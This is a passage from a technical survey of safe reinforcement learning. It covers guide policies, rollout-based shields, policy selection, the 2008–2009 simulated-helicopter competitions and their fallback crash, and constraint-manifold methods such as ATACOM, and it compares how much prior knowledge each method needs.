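SaGui, short for "safe guide", separates safety from the task more completely. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train the guide in a controlled environment that supplies safety costs but no task reward. The guide earns reward for moving around, so it learns to explore widely and safely. A second policy, the student, then learns the task in the target environment. One guide can serve many students with different tasks.

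In the more successful of two versions, the student starts each episode and the guide takes over for the rest of it once the student incurs its first cost. The student also earns a bonus for choosing actions the guide would likely choose. The weight on this bonus rises when the student is unsafe and falls as it becomes safer.

The team tested SaGui on three simulated navigation tasks, ten times each. The version with the switch stayed within the cost limit throughout training. The only competitor to do so had help from an expert policy that had already trained on the target task. Three other comparisons show why both the student and the guide have to act:

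- When only the guide acted, the robot stayed safe but the student did not learn a safe, high-earning policy.
- When only the student acted, it eventually became safe but broke the limit early in training.
- When the guide's share of control shrank on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the student did, the robot exceeded the limit on the two harder tasks.

Pre-training alone was not enough either, because policies that started out safe could become unsafe as they continued training on the new task.

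SaGui switches to the guide only after the student incurs a cost, instead of predicting harm beforehand. This can work if the budget tolerates a few minor costs per episode, but not if the first cost is a collision with a person. The switch also ignores how much of the budget remains. For example, if the student incurs a cost of 1 and the guide then incurs 9.5, the total exceeds a budget of 10. SOOPER's sum would have included both costs.

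The guarantee for the guide also assumes that every policy has the same expected cost in both environments, so it does not cover a sim-to-real gap in safety. An earlier workshop version, *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describes the result more cautiously, as preventing violations "almost completely".

### Checking actions with rollouts

A shield can also run many rollouts before each action and count how many end in harm. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) does this in a learned model of Atari video games. The method needs labels for unsafe states but no simulator or fallback at the start. It learns the model, the task policy and the fallback together.

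Before each action, the shield runs 512 rollouts of 15 steps in the learned model. It extends the check to 30 steps with networks that estimate the cost beyond the end of each rollout. The aim is at least a 90% chance of staying safe, but the shield allows 9 percentage points for error, so at least 99% of the rollouts have to be safe. Six unsafe rollouts trigger the fallback.

If the model's next-step probabilities are within 0.003 of the real ones, the paper's theorem gives only about 75% confidence that 512 rollouts of 30 steps keep the error within this margin.

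The experiment counted violations over 10 million training steps in each of five games. All three methods in the table learned with the same kind of model:

| Game | No safety method | Lagrangian penalty | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
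| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

The shield reduced violations by 21% to 97% compared with no safety method, and its best scores were similar or higher. But each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. On Enduro, two standard algorithms without a learned model had fewer violations than the shield. Even the lowest violation count in the table is nearly 11,000, which would be unacceptable outside a game. The counts are high mainly because the fallback also starts untrained and offers little protection early on.

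*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) starts with much more knowledge. Dyna-Q is an algorithm that learns from real steps and from steps simulated in a model. The shield receives a safe fallback controller and a list of every state that each action could lead to, so it can rule out violations completely as long as the list is correct.

In this design, looking ahead improves performance rather than safety. If the planned route is not safe for the next $N$ steps, the agent simulates nearby alternatives, with the shield correcting any unsafe moves, and picks the best one. The team trained an agent on a small grid and then added obstacles across its usual path. With a plain shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop", the agent stayed safe but never reached the goal. With $N = 1$, the agent found a new route and took 6% more steps on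 average than the shortest path. With $N = 2$, it took 5% more, but computing time per step rose from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds.

Looking ahead was not always better. In a second test, a gate on the route opened at the third time step. The plain shield made the agent wait at the gate, which happened to be the fastest solution.

### Choosing a policy before each trip

*SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) uses real data to choose among whole policies. It first produces a varied collection of policies in simulation. The robot then tries one policy in each real episode, and the results update a reward model and a safety model, which both start from the simulated experience. The robot next tries the most promising policy that the safety model predicts will be safe.

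In simulated and real robot experiments, SafeAPT found high-performing policies within a few minutes of real-world operation. It keeps violations low but can't rule them out, because its safety model has to improve through real episodes. It can also choose only from policies already in its collection. If none of them can handle a wet floor, SafeAPT can only find the one that handles it least badly. Choosing a policy before each trip does not replace a shield, which can interrupt a trip that is going wrong, but a designer could combine the two.

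### How a handover can fail

The fallback can take over too late. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) illustrate this with a robot that checks only two squares ahead. It can avoid a nearby vat of acid, but it may step onto a conveyor belt that carries it into another vat further away. Longer rollouts would reveal the danger, but prediction errors grow with each step.

If a shield only checks for harm within a short horizon, it misses later danger. A short horizon has the opposite effect when the shield requires the fallback to reach a safe region within it, as in Goodall and Belardinelli's test for recoverable states. The shield then intervenes too often, which is the safer mistake. With either test, the designer also has to allow for delays. At 2 metres per second, a delay of a tenth of a second adds 0.2 metres to the stopping distance.

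Poor predictions can also delay the switch, especially at the start of learning. Goodall and Belardinelli's recoverable-state shield had a safe fallback from the beginning, but some violations occurred early in training, when the learned model's uncertainty estimates were not yet accurate. By the end of training, the shield prevented every violation in all ten test environments.

The fallback can be unsafe in unusual states. Engineers might test it on hundreds of trips from the loading dock, but the learned policy may hand over control at full speed on a wet floor, a state the fallback would never have reached on its own. Braking, the obvious emergency action, is dangerous if a forklift is close behind. In a 2009 competition, a simulated helicopter crashed while its fallback was flying it. SOOPER's theorem avoids the problem by assuming that, from every state, the fallback's expected cost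 is no higher than that of the best safe policy, which is a strong assumption for a policy trained on limited data.

Engineers can test whether the fallback is safe after a handover by running the learned policy in the evaluation environment, saving the states in which it hands over control, and starting the fallback from a fresh sample of those states. If 300 independent handovers all end safely, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. This bound applies only in the simulation and only to handovers by that version of the learned policy.

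The learned policy may also never take over from the fallback. Goodall and Belardinelli tested their recoverable-state shield on a simulated one-legged robot that was supposed to hop forward. The shield intervened at every step, so the fallback, not the learned policy, kept the robot upright and earned the full 1,000 points for not falling. They attribute this to using a simple fallback that was provably safe in too small a region.

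SOOPER can get stuck in a similar way. If the pessimistic forecast is over budget for every action the learned policy proposes at the start of a trip, the fallback drives the whole way. The robot then collects data only on the fallback's usual route, which may do little to reduce the uncertainty elsewhere. Designers should record how often the fallback is in control, as Wendl and colleagues did, along with reward and cost. If the fallback stays in control nearly 100% of the time, they need a better fallback, a more accurate model or a less pessimistic forecast. The easiest change is to make the forecast less pessimistic by lowering $\lambda$, but this also weakens the protection against model errors.

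## A worked case: simulated helicopters in two competitions

In 2008 and 2009, Koppejan and Whiteson tried policies selected offline, a learned model and a fallback on the same control problem, and later investigated why each had succeeded or failed. *Neuroevolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Generalized Control of Simulated Helicopters* (2011) describes how they won the first competition and lost the second because of a single crash.

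### The task

In the Reinforcement Learning Competition, researchers submitted learning programs to be scored on shared problems. *Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition* (Whiteson, Tanner and White, 2010) describes six problems and a new evaluation procedure meant to encourage robust methods. One problem was to keep a simulated helicopter hovering at a fixed point. The simulator was based on flight data from a radio-controlled helicopter, the XCell Tempest.

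An episode lasted ten minutes of simulated time. The agent observed the helicopter's state and set four controls ten times a second. It lost points at every step according to how far the helicopter was from hovering still at the target. The helicopter crashed if it strayed more than 20 metres, moved faster than 5 metres per second along any axis, tilted more than 30 degrees or spun faster than two turns per second. A crash ended the episode, and the agent received the worst possible score for the remaining time.

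A method that crashed the helicopter at the start of an episode lost about 10 million points. In trials for the 2009 event, one of the better methods lost about 216 points in an episode without a crash. It would therefore take about 46,000 such episodes to lose as many points as one immediate crash.

Each test run also had its own wind, which the agent could not observe directly. In 2008 the wind was constant, with a speed of up to 5 metres per second in either direction along each of two horizontal axes. The organisers released ten versions of the helicopter for training, each with a different wind, but did not say what varied between them. The competition had 15 runs of 1,000 episodes, with a new wind for each run.

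Although the target environment was a simulator, crashing there could lower the final score, because every episode counted towards it. The ten training versions served as evaluation environments, where crashes did not affect that score.

### Seeding evolution with a safe policy

Koppejan and Whiteson produced their policies by neuroevolution. The algorithm creates many variants of a starting neural network, flies the simulated helicopter with each one for an episode, and replaces low-scoring networks with altered copies of better ones. Finding a good policy took tens of thousands of episodes, and many of the candidates crashed.

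The competition software included a baseline policy that never crashed but hovered poorly. Researchers call starting evolution from such a policy seeding. Koppejan and Whiteson tried evolution with seeding and from scratch, each with two network layouts. The simple layout connected the inputs directly to the controls. The other had intermediate nodes in an arrangement that human experts had designed for flying helicopters. The team ran each of the four combinations ten times on each of the ten training versions, 400 runs in total.

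Seeding mainly made evolution faster. With the simple layout, seeded and unseeded runs ended with almost identical scores. With the expert layout, most unseeded runs eventually did about as well as seeded ones, but a few got stuck early with very bad scores. Those few gave the unseeded expert layout the worst average of the four combinations. Starting from a safe policy therefore also protected against an occasional failed search. Without a safe starting policy, designers could still detect a failed search and repeat it offline, using more computing time.

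The expert layout made more difference to the final policies. With seeding, policies that used it scored substantially better than those that used the simple layout. When the team flew the best policies in all ten training winds, none with the expert layout crashed, while those with the simple layout often crashed in winds they had not been trained in. Two algorithms that searched for a layout failed to find one better than the expert's.

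Even the expert-layout policies scored about ten times worse on average across all ten winds than in the wind they had evolved for. To score well, the agent had to find out during the run which policy suited the wind.

### Ten trials and a choice

For their 2008 entry, Koppejan and Whiteson evolved one policy for each of the ten training winds. In each competition run, the agent flew one episode with each policy, then used the best one for the remaining 990.

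One episode was enough to compare the policies, because the differences between them were large compared with the random variation between episodes. Otherwise, the policy that scored best might only have been lucky. Trying all ten was also safe, because none of them crashed in winds they had not evolved for.

Koppejan and Whiteson call this method "model-free" because the agent does not fit a model to its flights in the target environment. But the method's policies came from ten simulators that the organisers supplied, so it relied on substantial prior knowledge.

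The method won without crashing. Six entries completed the test, and only one of the other five avoided crashing. Those five each lost at least 100 times as many points as the method did.

One rival, from a team in Madrid, nevertheless kept pace for about the first third of the test. Martín H. and de Lope (2009) describe the team's approach in *Learning Autonomous Helicopter Flight with Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. This team also evolved neural networks, but did so during the competition, using the scored episodes to compare candidates. To limit the danger, the team started evolution from the baseline policy and allowed only very small changes to it. The agent still crashed three times and finished fourth. Small changes can add up, and each new network made its first flight in the target environment.

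In another event of the same competition, José Antonio Martín H. had more success with a learner that started with no information. Agencia SINC's news release *Un modelo computacional desarrollado en la FIUPM gana la competición internacional* (2008) reports that his program won the Polyathlon, in which it had to learn 14 problems without knowing what kind each one was. The problems included a game of cat and mouse and the acrobot, a two-link pendulum also used in the tests of *Guided Safe Shooting*. For the helicopter, his team chose instead to start with a policy that did not crash.

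Neural networks were probably not essential to the winning result. In *Genetic programming for generalised helicopter hovering control*, Dracopoulos and Effraimidis (2012) used genetic programming, which evolves programs or formulas rather than network weights. Their controllers performed about as well as the 2008 winner.

### Fitting a model to the flight data

During the 2008 competition, Koppejan and Whiteson could not learn a model accurate enough to evolve policies in. They succeeded afterwards, using equations that earlier researchers had developed for hovering helicopters. Two of the six equations show the general form:

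$$u_{t+1} - u_t = C_u u_t + g_u + D_u + w_u,$$

$$p_{t+1} - p_t = C_p p_t + C_{a_1} a_1 + D_p + w_p.$$

Here $u$ is the speed along one of the helicopter's horizontal axes, and $p$ is the rate at which it rotates around an axis. The terms on the right determine how much each changes in one step:

- $C_u u_t$ and $C_p p_t$ depend on the current motion, as drag does.
- $g_u$ is the part of gravity that acts along the axis, which depends on how far the helicopter is tilted.
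- $C_{a_1} a_1$ is the effect of one of the four controls.
- $D_u$ and $D_p$ are constant pushes.
- $w_u$ and $w_p$ are random noise.

The other four equations cover sideways speed, vertical speed and the two remaining rotations. Adding the changes to the current speeds gives the next speeds, and adding the speeds to the current position gives the next position.

These equations contain a good deal of knowledge about flight. For example, no control appears in the equation for $u$. A helicopter moves horizontally by tilting, so the controls affect $u$ only through rotation and the gravity term. A learner given this equation only has to estimate the constants $C$ and $D$ and the amount of noise, instead of having to discover the connection from flight data.

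The equations have no term for wind. But a steady wind pushes on a hovering helicopter with nearly constant force, so the fitting procedure can include its effect in $D$. This works as long as the helicopter stays close to the target and keeps roughly the same orientation.

Koppejan and Whiteson compared three ways to estimate the constants from one episode. The first used evolution to match the episode's total reward, which the model has to predict when it scores policies. The other two minimised the error in predicting the next state, one by evolution and the other by linear regression, a standard method for fitting straight-line relationships. To compare the models, the team evolved policies in each and flew them in the corresponding target environment.

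Matching the total reward gave much less useful models, although it seemed closer to the purpose. A likely reason is that each episode provides about 6,000 next-state predictions to check but only one total, and many wrong sets of constants can produce the correct total. Linear regression gave the best models and needed only one pass through the data, while evolution needed about 2,000 trial models.

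The team then compared complete methods on 100 new test winds, with 1,000 episodes in each. All the model-based runs began with what Koppejan and Whiteson call the generic policy. They had evolved it in still air, and it did not crash in any of the 2008 winds.

The simpler model-based method flew one episode with the generic policy, fitted a model, evolved a new policy in it and used that policy for the rest of the run. It did worse than trying ten ready-made policies. Noise in the single episode sometimes made the model inaccurate, so the policy evolved in it flew badly in the target environment.

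The other version refitted the model to all the flights so far after every episode, then evolved a new policy. It stopped once the policy scored at least as well in the target environment as the model had predicted. This rule also guards against exploitation of model errors, because a policy that scores well only in the model does not end the process. The method usually found an accurate model within a few episodes and lost fewer points overall than the competition winner, which had to fly its first ten episodes with policies that mostly suited other winds.

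### Changing wind in 2009

For the 2009 competition, the organisers made the wind vary during each flight. Along each horizontal axis, its speed after $t$ seconds was

$$\text{wind}(t) = A \sin(\omega t + \phi) + m,$$

where $m$ is a steady component of up to 5 metres per second and $A$ sets the size of the swings, also up to 5. The phase $\phi$ determines where in the cycle the wind starts. The highest value of $\omega$ was $20\pi$, or ten full cycles a second, as fast as the agent could adjust the controls.

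A constant $D$ cannot represent such a wind. If the wind pushes the helicopter forwards for two seconds and backwards for the next two, the average push is zero, and the fitted model predicts still air. More flight data would only give a more precise estimate of the average. Koppejan and Whiteson did not know the wind formula during the competition. They tried several guesses, including a steady vertical wind, but none gave a better model than the 2008 equations.

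The ready-made policies were also less reliable. In 80 trial runs on the ten training versions, the agent tried all the policies except the one evolved for the version it was facing, and about 10% of the runs ended in a crash. The model-based method, refitted after every episode, did not crash in 80 runs, but it averaged −448 points per episode, compared with −216 for the model-free method when the latter did not crash. The model-based method still had the better overall score because the penalty for crashing was so large.

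By the formula given earlier, eighty runs without a crash are compatible with a crash rate as high as 3.7%. Informal experiments before the competition suggested that policies evolved in the model crashed about 0.5% of the time.

Koppejan and Whiteson therefore combined the two approaches. In each run, the hybrid agent worked as follows:

1. Fly two ready-made policies for one episode each. The team chose two that had never crashed in the other training winds.
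2. Fit a model to the data from both flights.
3. Evolve three policies separately in this model, and fly each for one episode.
4. Use the best of the five policies for the rest of the run.

At every step, the agent also checked the helicopter's position, speed and rotation rate along each axis. If any of them was outside the range from −0.5 to 0.5, the generic policy took over, and the agent then discarded the failed policy and evolved a replacement. This rule is simpler than SOOPER's later one because it uses fixed limits and doesn't forecast what will happen after the handover.

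In 80 trial runs, the hybrid scored significantly better than the model-free method, but its advantage over the model-based method was less certain. In one run, a policy evolved in the model was flying the helicopter when the alarm went off, and the generic policy prevented a crash.

### The twentieth run

The 2009 competition had 20 runs, each with a new wind. Three entries finished, and one scored far worse than the other two. Over the first 19 runs, the updated Madrid agent lost 85% more points than the hybrid.

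In the third episode of the twentieth run, the hybrid was trying a policy it had evolved in its model. The helicopter entered a dangerous state, the alarm went off and the generic policy took over, but it could not stabilise the helicopter, which crashed. The penalty dropped Koppejan and Whiteson to second place, behind Madrid.

To find out whether this was bad luck, they ran more tests after the organisers released the details. The hybrid crashed in 1% of runs and the model-free method in 2.67%. The article describes this experiment as 60 runs per method, but the percentages match 3 and 8 crashes in 300 runs. With so few crashes, the difference could be due to chance.

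At a crash rate of 1%, the chance of at least one crash in 20 runs is about 18%, so the hybrid was moderately unlucky. It also spent more time under the generic policy, which hovered less well, so its final score in these tests was no better than the model-free method's.

Koppejan and Whiteson first checked whether the alarm or the fallback had caused the crashes. The alarm had gone off well before the crashes, so they concluded that the fallback, the generic policy, was the problem. Evolution had selected that policy for a high score in still air, where it had little need to recover from fast or tilted flight.

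The team replaced it with the baseline policy from the competition software, which was designed only to avoid crashing. The hybrid then completed 300 runs without a crash, and its score roughly matched the Madrid agent's. The baseline hovered less accurately than the generic policy when neither crashed, but this lowered the score far less than occasional crashes did.

The change from a 1% crash rate to no crashes in 300 runs is weak statistical evidence by itself, since a crash rate of about 1% could still produce 300 clean runs. The finding that the alarm had worked in time makes the explanation more convincing.

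The team had preferred the generic policy because it scored better in training and seemed just as safe, but the ten training winds turned out to be misleadingly easy.

Koppejan and Whiteson could not repeat the comparison with the Madrid agent. They had its source code, but its behaviour also depended on network weights from improvised training before the competition, and the Madrid team could not supply those weights. The agent's 20 competition runs are compatible with a crash rate of up to 14%. In a later comparison, *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) found that the evolutionary method behind the 2009 winner crashed, always early in learning.

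The same work tested PI-SRL, which first learns to imitate a safe baseline and then explores around it at an adjustable level of risk. At low and medium risk, the helicopter never crashed but hovered poorly. Unlike the evolutionary method, PI-SRL had its accidents later in learning, after moving further from the baseline.

Koppejan and Whiteson also note that the method with the highest expected score may not have the best chance of winning if it occasionally crashes. They suggest that competition agents should account for risk and the number of test runs.

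### A task with no safe policy

In both competitions, at least one policy never crashed in any wind, so an agent could always collect its first flight data safely. Koppejan and Whiteson designed a third task without this advantage. They removed the wind and varied 12 constants in the equations of motion, drawing each from a normal distribution centred on its usual value. The standard deviation was 30% of that value, so a constant that is normally 10 was between 7 and 13 in about two thirds of the helicopters.

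The helicopters varied so much that no policy could fly all of them without crashing, so trying ten ready-made policies was too dangerous. The model-based method still needed flight data, so its first flight had to use a policy with the lowest possible risk of crashing.

The team evolved this first policy across many randomly drawn helicopters, as in domain randomization. Evolution made good progress only when they judged each candidate on at least five flights, though one flight was enough for good results when the standard deviation was 20%.

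Giving every candidate five flights wastes much of the computing time on policies that are obviously bad. Koppejan and Whiteson adapted a technique called selection races, which gives more flights to candidates whose ranking is still unclear. In each generation, 50 policies competed for 20 places as parents of the next generation:

1. Fly every policy once, then calculate a confidence interval for its average score.
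2. Give each undecided policy another flight, and recalculate its interval.
3. Select a policy when its lower limit is above the upper limits of at least 30 others. At most 19 policies can then be better, so it belongs in the top 20.
4. Discard a policy when its upper limit is below the lower limits of at least 20 others.
5. Stop when 20 policies have places, or when the undecided ones have had ten flights each. Fill any remaining places with the policies that have the best averages.

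The intervals were difficult to calculate because a crash costs so much. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, gives a margin after $t$ flights of

$$c_t = R\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/(1-\delta))}{2t}},$$

where $R$ is the range of possible scores and $\delta$ is the confidence level. With a range of 10 million, ten flights and 95% confidence, the margin is about 4.3 million points. Once most policies had stopped crashing, the differences between them were tiny in comparison, so this bound could never separate them.

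Koppejan and Whiteson used narrower intervals that assume normally distributed scores. They acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong, but the method worked well in practice. The method is weakest when crashes are rare. A policy that crashes on 1 flight in 100 has a 90% chance of completing ten flights without a crash, and its interval then doesn't reflect the risk of crashing.

They also had to change how the intervals were updated. In the original technique, intervals could only get narrower, so a policy that flew well twice and then crashed could keep a high lower limit. It could still be selected even after its average fell below that limit. The revised version recalculated both limits after every flight.

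Selection races found better policies than flying each candidate five times, at every confidence level the team tried. The team then used the resulting policies to collect the first flight data in 100 test runs. After 500,000 evaluations, the policy from selection races led to significantly better final scores than one evolved only on the standard helicopter. The five-flight policy was only marginally better than the standard one, and that difference could be due to chance. Some runs still included crashes, which also made the comparison between the two sampling methods inconclusive.

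### The role of expert knowledge

The successful methods used several kinds of prior knowledge. The organisers supplied training simulators and a policy that never crashed, and helicopter researchers had supplied a network layout and the form of the equations. In the third task, Koppejan and Whiteson also gave the agent the distribution from which they drew the helicopters. The equations had the right form in that task by design, because the helicopters differed in the same constants that the agent had to estimate.

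Koppejan and Whiteson conclude that model-based methods are feasible for this problem only when designers have enough expertise to choose a suitable form for the model, but that these methods can then greatly outperform model-free ones. The competition results support this, since the same equations and fitting method worked in 2008, when the wind was steady, and failed in 2009, when it changed during a flight.

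The evidence for "only" is weaker. The three fitting methods the team compared all used the same linear equations, so the comparison does not show how a more flexible model would perform. A neural network, such as those in SOOPER's model, might learn some effects that the equations leave out. But it would still need information about the wind, because a forecast based only on the helicopter's current state cannot distinguish a strengthening gust from a weakening one.

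Koppejan and Whiteson say that, strictly speaking, their results support no claims about other domains, particularly because they had tuned their methods to these tasks. They still expect the dangers of exploration to matter in other settings where one wrong action can be disastrous, such as physical robots, rescue work and financial trading.

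## How much prior knowledge the methods need

The helicopter methods relied on several kinds of prior knowledge, and other methods start with different kinds. What an agent knows at the start largely determines whether it can avoid harm from its first real trip or has to cause some harm to learn what to avoid.

### Seven kinds of knowledge

| Knowledge | What it allows | How engineers obtain it | What happens if it is wrong |
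|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Predicting harm before acting | Equations, a simulator, or a model fitted to records | The agent takes dangerous actions that look safe, or rejects safe ones |
| Harm labels | Telling harmful states or trajectories from harmless ones | Written rules, sensors, human judgement | The agent ignores harms that have no label, or avoids harmless states |
| Safe starting policy | Collecting the first real data; serving as a fallback | A hand-written controller, or training in a simulator or on records | The agent causes harm from the first trip, and the fallback fails when needed |
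| Past data | Fitting a model or policy without new trips | Operating logs, demonstrations | The agent has to guess in situations that the records leave out |
| Related tasks | Avoiding actions that were bad in every earlier task | Training on those tasks first | The agent avoids useful actions or repeats dangerous ones |
| Smoothness constants | Drawing conclusions about a state from its neighbours | Physics, or estimates from data | If too low, the safety guarantee is false; if too high, the agent barely explores |
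| Resets | Repeating a trial from a chosen state | A simulator, a person or a second machine | Trials start from the wrong state, or damage carries over |

Some kinds of prior knowledge can replace others. Engineers can compute a safe policy from the dynamics and a cost function, or use a safe policy to collect data for estimating the dynamics. Harm labels alone cannot prevent the first accident if they come from a robot's sensor that detects collisions only after they happen.

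The methods described so far start with the following, in addition to a reward:

| Method | Starting knowledge |
|---|---|
| Guided Safe Shooting | A cost function |
| Sorting good and bad trajectories (Hoang and colleagues) | A cost function, a simulator and some good trajectories |
| TraCeS | One safety label per trajectory, and a simulator |
| Certified Safety Curation | Recorded trajectories, comparisons between clips and a few hundred labels |
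| Sim-to-Lab-to-Real | Simulated rooms of two kinds, and the distance to the nearest obstacle |
| SPiDR | A simulator with ranges for its parameters, a cost function and a large enough penalty for disagreement |
| RAMU | One simulator, a cost function and a suitable size for the random shifts |
| Dejavu | A safe policy already running in the target environment, and its records |
| SOOPER | Known Lipschitz constants, a bound on model complexity, noise of known form and a safe prior policy |
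| SaGui | A controlled environment with the same safety costs as the target |
| Recoverable-state shield | A safe fallback and a region where it can keep the system |
| Atari shield | Labels for unsafe states |
| Dyna-Q shield | A safe fallback and a complete list of possible next states |
| SafeAPT | A simulator that can produce a varied collection of policies |
| Helicopter hybrid | Ten simulators, a policy that seemed safe and the form of the equations |

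SOOPER's safety theorem depends on all four of its items. The Lipschitz constants are the smoothness constants from the first table, and the bound on complexity limits how hard the dynamics are to learn. If engineers only guess these values, the method may still work, but the theorem no longer guarantees safety.

Guided Safe Shooting and the Atari shield start with the least prior knowledge. Neither has a simulator, past data or a safe policy, and both entered unsafe states while learning.

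### Known dynamics and known constraints

Liu's (2025) doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Darmstadt, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, examines how the amount of domain knowledge relates to the level of safety. It starts with a method that is given both the robot's dynamics and its constraints, then replaces the constraints, and finally the dynamics, with learned estimates.

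The first method is ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold". It redefines the agent's actions so that none of them breaks a constraint if the model is right, whereas a shield replaces dangerous actions. With ATACOM, the agent therefore doesn't need a safe starting policy or a fallback.

Engineers write each constraint as $k(s) \le 0$ and add a slack variable $\mu \ge 0$, which measures how much room is left:

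$$c(s,\mu) = k(s) + \mu = 0.$$

The combinations of state and slack that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an article by ATACOM's designers, compares the method to moving on a sphere: a point whose velocity is always tangent to the sphere stays on it. The controller is

$$\begin{bmatrix} u_s \\ u_\mu \end{bmatrix} = -J_u^{\dagger}\psi - \lambda J_u^{\dagger} c + B_u a.$$

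The agent chooses only $a$, and the matrix $B_u$ turns this choice into motion along the surface. The term with $\psi$ cancels any drift towards the limit, such as that caused by a person walking towards the robot. The term with $\lambda$ pulls the system back if small errors move it off the surface. $J_u$ describes how the robot's control $u_s$ and the slack's control $u_\mu$ change $c$, and $J_u^{\dagger}$ is its pseudoinverse.

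Suppose the warehouse robot must stay half a metre from a shelf, and $\mu$ is its remaining distance to that limit. In the simplest version of ATACOM, an action $a$ towards the shelf produces the speed

$$v = a\,\frac{\beta\mu}{\sqrt{1+\beta^2\mu^2}}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, an action of 1 metre per second moves the robot at 0.71 metres per second when it is a metre from the limit, at 0.10 when it is 10 centimetres away, and not at all at the limit. A larger $\beta$ lets the robot keep its speed for longer, but the controller then has to adjust more often.

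*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on air hockey. A robot arm with seven joints had to hit a puck into a goal without exceeding its joint limits or striking the table. In simulation, with a correct model, the arm broke a constraint in 0.1% of episodes, mainly because the controller made only 50 adjustments a second and the arm did not follow its commands exactly.

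The team then gave ATACOM wrong values for the arm's maximum speed, from 50% to 150% of the true value. When the value was too low, the arm generally broke fewer constraints but hit the puck more slowly and scored less often. When the value was too high, the arm broke more constraints because ATACOM relied on movements the arm could not make.

On the real arm, a policy trained in simulation scored in 12% of attempts, compared with 87% in the simulator. After 3,000 real episodes, which took about 24 hours, it scored in 71%. A conventional planning method scored in 30%. The largest constraint violation in the evaluation runs was close to zero.

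This is good evidence that a robot can learn safely on real hardware when engineers know its dynamics and constraints. But the robot also started with a policy trained in a simulator, because learning from scratch would have taken more than 100 hours, and a second robot put the puck back after each attempt. The constraints covered only the arm itself and a fixed table.

Moving obstacles require more knowledge. In a simpler simulation with a hand-written policy, Liu and colleagues varied the information the controller had about the obstacles' velocities. Ten obstacles circled at up to the robot's own top speed. The robot reached its target without a collision in 90% of 1,000 episodes when the controller had the exact velocities, 64% when it estimated them from noisy positions, and 34% when it treated the obstacles as stationary.

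Even exact velocities did not prevent every failure, because several obstacles could leave the robot with no safe move. The Robohub article gives the example of prey that can avoid each predator at every step and still end up surrounded. ATACOM keeps the robot within its limits at each step, but cannot guarantee that a safe action will still exist later.

### Learning the constraints

Some constraints are hard to write down. For example, the distance between a robot and a person depends on the position of the person's arms. ReDSDF, short for "regularized deep signed distance fields", trains a neural network to estimate such distances. Further from the object, where networks often extrapolate badly, it shifts to the simple distance from the object's centre.

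In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues combined this distance function with ATACOM. They trained a policy for two million steps in simulation, then tried it on a real shelf, where the arm had to reach two randomly placed targets. The trial showed that the policy could transfer, but two targets are too few to estimate how often it would hit the shelf. In slides on the thesis, Liu notes that the distance function also needs training data covering the various human and robot motions, so engineers still need domain knowledge, which they supply as examples instead of equations.

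Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, removed this separate training stage. Their method, D-ATACOM, knows the robot's dynamics but learns its constraint during reinforcement learning. It estimates the total future violation under the current policy,

$$V_F^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \max(k(s_t),0)\right],$$

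and limits the average of the worst cases. The agent does not need a formula for $k$, but it receives its value in each state it visits. A separate memory stores unsafe experiences so that the agent keeps learning from them after they become rare.

The team compared D-ATACOM with standard constrained algorithms on three simulated tasks and ran each method 25 times. In one task, a mobile robot had to avoid another robot with a moving arm. D-ATACOM had the best safety and final performance there, and was the only method that learned to move out of the way. In air hockey with a three-jointed arm, it was safer than the standard algorithms but learned more slowly, and it hit the puck more cautiously near the edges of the table.

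The air hockey test also compared D-ATACOM with two versions of ATACOM that used hand-written constraints. In one version, the constraint ensured that an arm within the limits could always stay within them, and D-ATACOM came close to that version's performance. The other version's constraint did not ensure this, and that version did about as badly on safety as an algorithm with no constraint.

A limit on position alone can have this flaw because it doesn't account for braking distance. The usual fix is to limit speed near the boundary too. For example, a rule might let the warehouse robot move at up to 2 metres per second when it is one metre from the boundary, but only half a metre per second when it is 25 centimetres away.

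Günster and colleagues acknowledge that training D-ATACOM directly on real robots remains difficult because it has to enter unsafe states to learn its constraint. It also could not handle the air hockey task with a seven-jointed robot, which ATACOM had learned with known constraints. A later extension of ATACOM, *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still relies on explicit joint limits, workspace boundaries and minimum heights for parts of the arm.

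### Learning without known dynamics

Liu's last step removes the dynamics. The agent instead learns the probability $\psi(s,a)$ that it will remain safe after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\psi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_b(s) + \gamma\,p_b(s)\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(s',a')],$$

where $p_b(s)$ is the probability that state $s$ is safe, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The discount factor $\gamma$ serves as the probability that the trip continues after each step. If every state is safe with probability 0.999 and $\gamma = 0.99$, then $\psi$ is about 0.91. In other words, a 0.1% risk per step gives about a 9% risk over trips that average 100 steps.

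The full method, DSPF, also estimates how uncertain this probability is. It adds a bonus for uncertainty before comparing the probability with the safety threshold, so the agent keeps trying unfamiliar actions. SPiDR and SOOPER instead penalize uncertainty. The bonus suits training in a simulator, but on a real machine it could lead the agent to try an action because its safety is uncertain.

Liu concludes that DSPF is effective for learning a policy that is safe by the end of training. ATACOM provides stronger safety because it also covers the learning period. The thesis therefore supports the view that removing prior knowledge weakens the safety a method can provide, but it does not show how many violations each missing piece of knowledge causes. The tasks and algorithms also change between steps, and only the air hockey test with the three-jointed arm directly compares known and learned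 constraints here.

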